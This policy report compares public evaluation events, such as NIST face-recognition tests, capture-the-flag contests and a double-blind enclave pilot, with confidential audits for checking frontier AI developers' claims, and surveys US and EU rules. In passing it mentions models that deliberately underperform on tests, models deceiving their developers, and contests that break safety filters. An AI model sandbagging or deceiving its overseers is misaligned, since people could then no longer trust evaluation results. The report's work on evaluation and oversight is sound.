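The results support the industry's claim that the technology has improved. Kaye, in *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*, reports that the share of searches that failed fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the error rate in comparing two good photographs fell by another factor of three between 2020 and 2025. But accuracy depends heavily on the photographs. The system that was best at matching police mugshots in March 2026 missed about one match in 500 on that task, and about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photos with visa photos.

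Claims that face recognition software works equally well for everyone fared much worse in testing. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. The rate of false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With visa-quality photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, although some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. A few very accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches, so their developers, unlike most of their competitors, could truthfully have claimed no measurable bias of that kind on this test.

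Greater accuracy has not closed these gaps. The Federation of American Scientists reports that among the ten best systems in March 2025, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. Some of this difference may come from mislabelled photographs or differences between countries' cameras. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading vendor, told the Federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

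In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used NIST's results to challenge advertising by IntelliVision, whose software is part of home security systems. The company had claimed "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" and "zero gender or racial bias". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the FTC used NIST's public data to show that the algorithm IntelliVision had submitted to NIST was not among the top 100. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) makes the same comparison. This refutes the accuracy claim, at least for the submitted algorithm.

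The FTC's only allegation about bias was that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claims. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the FTC, the proposed order bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing, and each violation of a final order can cost up to $51,744. Because NIST published every result by name, another agency could use the results to check advertising, although NIST had not run the tests for that purpose.

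### Why vendors take part

Much of the pressure on vendors to take part comes from buyers. Biometric Update describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many contracts, and some contracts explicitly require one. Patrick Grother, who led the 2018 tests, told Kaye that without such testing vendors have no idea how they compare with their rivals.

Vendors also use good ranks as advertising. ROC (2025) used its results to present itself as the leading American vendor. NIST publishes separate rankings for many kinds of photograph, which gives vendors many chances to find a flattering result. Even a low rank can produce a good headline if it is an improvement, as Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* shows. Entrust had risen from 289th place to 178th.

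Participation is voluntary, though, and Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not take part in the 2018 round. When the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% it recommended for police work. Neither side could cite a NIST result for Rekognition. The dispute was much like later ones over the harnesses used to test language models.

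As with Llama 4 Maverick, the version NIST tests may differ from the finished product, because vendors may submit prototypes. Grother and colleagues warn about this and advise anyone who uses face recognition to measure the accuracy of the algorithm they actually run, with their own images.

Even an established programme needs maintenance. In August 2025, NIST suspended its face and iris tests until 8 September to update its computers and bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

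### Which conditions fail for frontier models

The most important condition is that vendors hand over their software. Frontier developers guard their models' weights closely because the weights are expensive to produce and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

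Test questions are also harder to obtain for language models than for face recognition. US agencies photograph millions of identified people for visas, border checks and arrests, so NIST gets both the questions (the photos) and the answers (the identities) from other government work. Organisers of language model tests usually have to find people to write the questions and answers. NIST can also keep using the same task for years, whereas ARC Prize has already had to replace its puzzles twice. Face recognition software normally stays fixed until the vendor ships an upgrade, while a chatbot's developer can change the service at any time.

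NIST has tried testing AI applications more broadly, with far fewer entrants. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot was probably small because it was new and because no buyers insisted on seeing the results.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to test a closed model without either side handing its secrets to the other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. Both go into a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything held in its memory. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

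1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company. This gives the renter the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, so each side can compare it with the one it expects.
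4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to make sure their code works together.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code, with any trade secrets in the code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

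The hardware is meant to guarantee that the enclave's memory stays private and that the enclave is running the software it is supposed to run. To protect the memory, the chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so the cloud company can't read the memory even after removing it from the machine. To let others check the software, the manufacturer gives each chip unique secret numbers, from which the chip derives the key that signs the hash. A dishonest cloud company would have to break into the chip or get the manufacturer's help to fake a signature.

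These guarantees do not make the software inside the enclave trustworthy. If the model's code copied the questions and sent them to Google, the chip would still sign the hash of that code. The two sides therefore have to review each other's code.

Two organisations ran tests. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that OpenMined, also a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the process. An earlier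 trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, had used only public material.

The pilot did not fully follow the design. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting Google's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Evaluators have to trust the chip makers as well, because the lowest layers of the chips' software are secret.

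Google was therefore both the developer, which might want to see the questions, and the cloud company, which the enclave is supposed to keep out. The set-up seems to protect well against accidental leaks, such as questions ending up in an ordinary log and later in training data, but it is weaker against a developer determined to cheat. Renting the enclave from one of the developer's competitors would help, although the uninspected code would still be a problem.

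The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot gave the public no test of claims about how safely Gemini responds. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small 2025 model that ran on a single Nvidia H100. The method has not yet been extended to larger models, which need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5% and say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. A developer can still refuse to take part or withhold its approval at the last step, and the procedure does not require anyone to publish the results.

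### AI teams in human hacking contests

An enclave keeps questions secret, but someone still has to write them and draw out the model's best performance. Hacking contests for people already produce new questions throughout the year. In a "capture the flag" contest, each challenge hides a string of text, the flag, which a team can find only by breaking a code or exploiting a software weakness.

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, opened two such contests to AI teams (*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, 2025). The company Hack The Box supplied the challenges.

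| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| AI agents | 7 | 4 |
| Best AI agent's result | 19 of 20 challenges | 20 of 62 challenges |
| Best AI agent's rank | 20th | 859th |
| That rank as a share of registered teams | Top 5% | Top 11% |
| That rank as a share of teams that solved something | Top 13% | Top 22% |

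The last two rows show how much the result depends on who counts as a competitor. Petrov and Volkov say that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans in Cyber Apocalypse, but half of the registered teams solved nothing, and many may never have tried. The AI outperformed about 78% of the teams that solved something.

The smaller contest also suited AI unusually well. Its challenges were all in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), and the agents could solve them without connecting to another machine. About two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required such connections, which Palisade's own three agents couldn't handle. The best of the three came 2,496th.

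AI has since done well in much harder contests. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-5 came 25th in one of that year's most difficult events, which used newly written challenges. It finished ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

### Paying outsiders to show what a model can do

Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for whoever gets the best performance out of AI on a given task. They argue that a single team often underestimates what a model can do. For example, Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software attack, and Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. Hundreds of hacking contests already take place every year, so funders would only need to pay for prizes and coordination. The prize pool for the AI vs. Humans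 contest was $7,500.

The two contests provide only modest evidence that a crowd elicits more than a good team working alone. In AI vs. Humans, four agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges. One was Palisade's entry, off-the-shelf Claude Code with a suitable prompt, which finished one place behind the best outside entry. In Cyber Apocalypse, an outside team did far better than Palisade, but mainly because Palisade's software wasn't built for that kind of challenge. That result still supports having several teams, since any one team can overlook something basic.

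The $7,500 prize pool also did not cover the entrants' work. The winning AI team, CAI, had spent about 500 hours developing its system, so even the entire pool would have paid it only $15 an hour. Another entrant, however, solved 19 challenges after 17 hours of work. CAI had other reasons to enter, and its paper, *CAI* (2025), presents the contest as a benchmark of its product. Palisade also invited nine companies that specialise in AI hacking tools, but none took part. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these companies, unlike vendors of face recognition software, don't need a public ranking to win customers.

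Bounties would have to be much larger for abilities that are expensive to demonstrate. Suppose a serious attempt takes 500 hours at $100 an hour, and a team thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning. It would need a $250,000 prize to break even on labour alone, more than 30 times Palisade's pool. Computing could be another large expense, since the bigger of the o3 preview's two ARC runs cost $456,000. If nobody won, the organisers couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the prize was too small.

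Public bounties are poorly suited to testing for dangerous abilities, because the winning entry might be a working method for causing harm. Hacking is a partial exception, since organisers can build harmless targets and hacking contests already exist. A biology bounty would probably have to be private and open only to vetted people, as OpenAI's is.

A contest also can't measure how much a model helps. METR (2026) describes a controlled trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks in molecular biology. AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed the three core tasks from start to finish, which surprised many experts. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how well novices would do without AI. A contest would have identified the most successful novice, who might have succeeded without AI.

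### What a quarterly event would cost

Suppose an organiser tests ten systems every three months. Each system gets 100 new short-answer questions, which a program marks, and ten research problems, which experts mark. Organisers publish computing costs and prize funds more readily than labour costs, so the working hours in this estimate are assumptions, all priced at $100 an hour.

| Item | Basis | Cost per event |
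|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 100 short questions | 10 hours each | $100,000 |
| Preparing ten research problems | 20 hours each | $20,000 |
| Marking 100 proofs | Average of 2.5 referees per proof, 4 hours each | $100,000 |
| Computing for ten systems | $1,552 to $10,000 each | $16,000–$100,000 |
| Prizes for outside teams | Palisade's pool to Gray Swan's late-2025 pool | $7,500–$40,000 |
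| Total | | About $240,000–$360,000 |

The number of referees follows First Proof's practice. The lower computing figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, which reports that running one independent firm's full set of tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1,552. The upper figure is ARC Prize's official limit per run. First Proof's computing costs were mostly below $5,000 per system, so adding the research problems should not change the range much.

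Four events a year would cost roughly $1 million to $1.4 million, not counting permanent staff or legal work. People's time makes up 60% to 90% of the total, so the estimate depends more on the assumed hours than on the price of computing. Halving the sampling error on the short questions would take 400 of them, which would add $300,000 to the cost of each event.

Computing could cost more than people if the tests used long agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra's most expensive run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost almost $50,000, and ten runs at that price would cost more than everything else in the table combined. The organiser could save money by using enclaves, because questions that developers never see can be reused. If one set of short questions lasted a year, the organiser would save $300,000 in writing costs, though some of that saving would go on lawyers and code review. Reusing questions would also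 require a limit on submissions like NIST's.

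## Whether public events could serve as audits of frontier models

An audit is a check against a stated standard by a party that has a right to see the evidence and a duty to report what it finds. A financial auditor, for example, compares a company's accounts with accounting rules, can ask for the invoices behind them, and has to give an opinion even if the company objects.

Public evaluation events usually have a standard, but it is often unsuitable for an audit. A contest's scoring rule determines who did best, whereas an audit needs a rule for deciding whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic's classifier challenge and the 2024 DEF CON contest are among the few events that started from something a developer had published. Few organisers have a duty to report, so NIST could leave its red-teaming report unpublished.

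Organisers also lack a right of access. They can buy access to a released model, but ARC Prize still couldn't test Claude Fable 5 on its usual terms. They also can't demand to see training data or the scores of variants a developer kept private. NIST's face recognition tests come closest to an audit because NIST publishes every result by name, but vendors still decide whether to enter.

### Three views of what should be central

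The case for relying mainly on public contests is that readers don't have to trust the tester. Dominus could recalculate ForecastBench's rankings because the data were public, and reviewers could correct DARPA's success rates. The reader of a confidential audit gets only a signed conclusion and can't tell whether the auditor asked easy questions. Contests also reward people for finding faults, while an auditor usually earns the same fee whether or not they find any. Sculley and colleagues argue that a contest also tests many systems on new questions at the same time, which separate audits do not.

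*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for confidential audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and founded AVERI, the non-profit that took part in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot. The paper proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", which could include the model's internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and staff interviews.

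Brundage and colleagues argue that judging a company by testing one component in isolation is an "abstraction error", because risk comes from the whole organisation and not only from its models. For example, thieves can steal a model that did well on every test if the company's servers are badly protected. Brundage and colleagues also expect outside tests to reveal less over time, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, publish less about risks to avoid helping attackers, and build models that deliberately underperform. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, so confidentiality need not prevent auditors from examining AI developers from the inside.

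The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it considers the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess particular systems. The second, its near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and covers the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. By this account, auditors today could not reliably catch a developer determined to deceive them.

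On the third view, events should supplement audits by producing leads. An event can cheaply show that a result doesn't match a developer's claim, but often can't show why. An auditor can find the reason in the developer's records, but needs to know where to look. For example, when the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick came 32nd on Arena, an auditor could have asked Meta for the scores of the other 26 variants and for the messages in which staff chose which one to announce. Auditors could also make events more reliable by confirming that the model a developer entered is the one it sells.

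### The disputed points

Voluntary participation is a problem for both contests and audits. A contest organiser can often test a released model without the developer's help, but an audit needs the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear costs that their rivals avoid. The Decoder reports that AVERI hopes business customers and insurers will demand audits even if governments don't. Buyers created that pressure in face recognition, but there is little sign of it so far for frontier models.

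Audits and government testers have the advantage in testing models before release. Brundage and colleagues cite problems in unreleased models that the British and American government institutes found and developers then fixed. Developers have entered unreleased models in contests too, but some did so anonymously, so those results can't be used to check a claim. The law probably isn't an obstacle. Under the California, New York and Illinois acts, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so entering an unreleased model in a contest probably wouldn't trigger the disclosures due at release.

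Audits also suit dangerous subjects better than public events do, though public events can still test safeguards. Anthropic ran a public contest on chemical weapons questions and published how many people passed each level, but not the answers. Organisers can withhold the answers when testing safeguards because it is useful just to know that a filter failed. Withholding details is much harder when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the evidence would be a detailed record of experts trying to elicit it.

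Public events can test a developer's internal models only if the developer offers them, and First Proof declined such offers. An auditor with access to the company's records could at least establish which models exist and what staff use them for.

Money can compromise either method. Contest organisers take sponsorship from the companies they test, and developers would normally pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from industry, and want rules against companies shopping around for a friendly auditor. The small pool of experts makes this difficult. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes in its author list that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. AVERI raised $7.5 million,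 some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. None of this shows bias, but a conflict of interest matters more in a confidential audit because outsiders can't check the work.

Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each finding include the conditions under which it expires. An annual audit is too slow to check a score, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the auditor reports, but a quarterly contest could keep up. Annual audits are better suited to slower-moving matters, such as whether the company follows its own safety rules.

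The third view therefore seems the best of the three, relying mainly on different methods for different claims. For scores and comparisons, a well-run event is better evidence than a confidential audit. For claims about internal models or absent abilities, audits should be central, and events can contribute little. Claims about safeguards need both. This arrangement is weak because a lead is useful only if someone is required to follow it up, and at present hardly anyone is.

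### What law and policy require

| Rule | Outside check required | Could a public event satisfy it? | Could an event support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No | Yes, as evidence for the auditor |
| California SB 53 | None, but developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators | There is no such duty to satisfy | Yes, as one of the disclosed evaluations |
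| New York's RAISE Act | None, with the same disclosure | There is no such duty to satisfy | Yes, in the same way |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation by independent outsiders, with exemptions | Perhaps in part, if the organisers are qualified | Yes |
| US testing before release | None, since government testing is voluntary | No | Slightly |

Illinois has the only American AI law with an audit requirement, according to DLA Piper (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, give it all the materials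 it reasonably needs, and publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor has to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the act that covers its safety framework, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A contest can't determine this, because it doesn't examine records or internal controls. However, the same part of the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a developer said that its filters reliably blocked help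 with chemical weapons and a contest then broke them, the auditor would have direct evidence about whether the developer had complied with that prohibition.

The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An event could therefore matter most for the developer's later statements, since a company that repeats a claim after a public refutation would struggle to call it reasonable. The rule does not cover a false score on a coding test unless the score bears on catastrophic risk. For other false scores, the more likely remedy is consumer protection law, which the FTC used against IntelliVision.

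According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a committee version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has no such requirement. Large developers must instead explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report for each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could list a red-teaming contest in that report. Singer and colleagues support this "trust but verify" approach, named after a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, but conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

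The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same disclosure rules. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that an earlier version required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. A contest organiser that obtained these records could have repeated a developer's test under the same conditions, which would have settled many arguments about harnesses. The amended act has no such requirement.

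The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside testing, but it is voluntary. Developers may use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they may show this by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. During the drafting, the European think tank interface described mandatory outside assessment before release as arguably the most contentious measure. The final text requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

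The second exemption could become a large loophole while qualified evaluators are scarce. Experienced contest organisers could help close it. An anonymous crowd probably wouldn't count as a qualified evaluator, but an organisation that used a crowd and had experts check the results might. A contest would still cover only some of the risks the code addresses.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. An executive order that June added a voluntary framework giving the government access for up to 30 days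 before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity benchmarking process and the threshold that determines which models it covers are classified.

The government may learn a great deal from classified tests, but the public can't use the results to check a developer's claim. A public contest could at most point government testers towards a weakness, as Gray Swan's contests have done with CAISI as a partner.

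More audit requirements may follow. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", which would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* shows that at least one large developer accepts the idea of mandatory audits. California has been working on a framework to help businesses find third-party assessors, according to CIO Dive.

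### Protection for outside testers

The American state laws do little for outsiders, such as contest participants and independent researchers, who find a problem. The whistleblower rules in Illinois and California protect only "covered employees", which in Illinois means the developer's staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

In all three states, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the authorities. But most categories of incident require an actual injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. Someone who breaks a safeguard in a contest would therefore rarely have an incident to report.

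Participants in an official contest have the organiser's permission, and usually the developer's, to attack the model. But someone who repeats the same attack after the contest may be breaking the developer's terms of use and could lose their account. Brundage and colleagues call for "safe harbors", which would legally protect good-faith research if testers follow established practices.

Under a similar provision in the EU code, signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing released models or publishing the findings, if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure procedure. Signatories also promise not to train on the evaluators' test material without permission, which would address one of ARC Prize's main worries. But the provision covers only evaluators the developer has accepted, which excludes most people who enter a public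 contest.

### A workable scheme

A state with an audit law like Illinois's could add public events to that law. Under the scheme below, the events would check scores, comparisons and claims about safeguards, while auditors would check claims that something is absent.

1. **Trigger.** A large developer releases a new or substantially changed model and publishes a claim about it. It files the claim with the state, naming the model version, the harness and the amount of computing used.
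2. **Fixed version.** The developer keeps that version available and unchanged until the process ends. Its auditor confirms that customers get the same model.
3. **Sealed test.** An accredited organiser tests the claim within 60 days, using new questions or attacks that the developer has not seen. It either retires the questions afterwards or runs them in an enclave, as in the double-blind pilot.
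4. **Two harnesses.** The organiser runs the model once in a standard harness and once in the developer's own. The standard result is for comparisons with rivals, and the other is for the developer's claim about its own system.
5. **Right of reply.** The developer sees the result ten working days before publication. It can correct factual errors and attach a response, but can't delay or edit the report.
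6. **Publication.** The organiser publishes both results, their costs and the number of attempts on a date set in advance. If the details would be dangerous, it publishes only the success rate and sends the rest to the developer and its auditor.
7. **Penalty for misstatement.** If the result contradicts the claim by more than a stated margin, the auditor must examine the developer's records. The state can fine the developer if they show that it knew, or should have known, that the claim was misleading.

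The last step treats a low score as a reason to investigate rather than a verdict, because a low score can have innocent causes. Suppose a developer claims 90% on a 400-question test, and its model scores 78% on 400 new questions. An older reference model, trained before either test existed, falls from 70% to 67%, which suggests that the new questions are about 3 points harder. That leaves 9 points of the 12-point drop unexplained. If the errors in all four scores are independent, the standard error of that 9-point gap is about 4.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be dismissed. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions. The gap would justify opening the records but would be a poor basis for a fine.

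Developers, rather than sponsors, could pay for the tests. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws, and an amendment could add the events to that charge. A quarterly event would cost $1 million to $1.4 million a year, as estimated earlier, so ten developers would each pay at most $140,000 a year. Tests of safeguards, larger question sets and the auditors' inquiries would cost more, but the total would still be small for companies with revenue above $500 million.

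Fines may be too small to deter anyone. Illinois's maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers, and $3 million for later ones. Publishing the contradiction would probably hurt a developer more, and a law could also require the developer to print the correction wherever it had made the claim.

The weakest point is the trigger, because a developer can avoid the process by making no claim precise enough to test. If a claim like "scores 90%" can lead to an investigation, companies will have a reason to make vague claims like "our most capable model yet" instead, and the public may end up with less information than it has now. The state could require a minimum set of testable claims for every release, just as existing laws require summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. But then officials would have to decide which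 tests matter and replace them as they become less informative, and developers would know years in advance what to train for.
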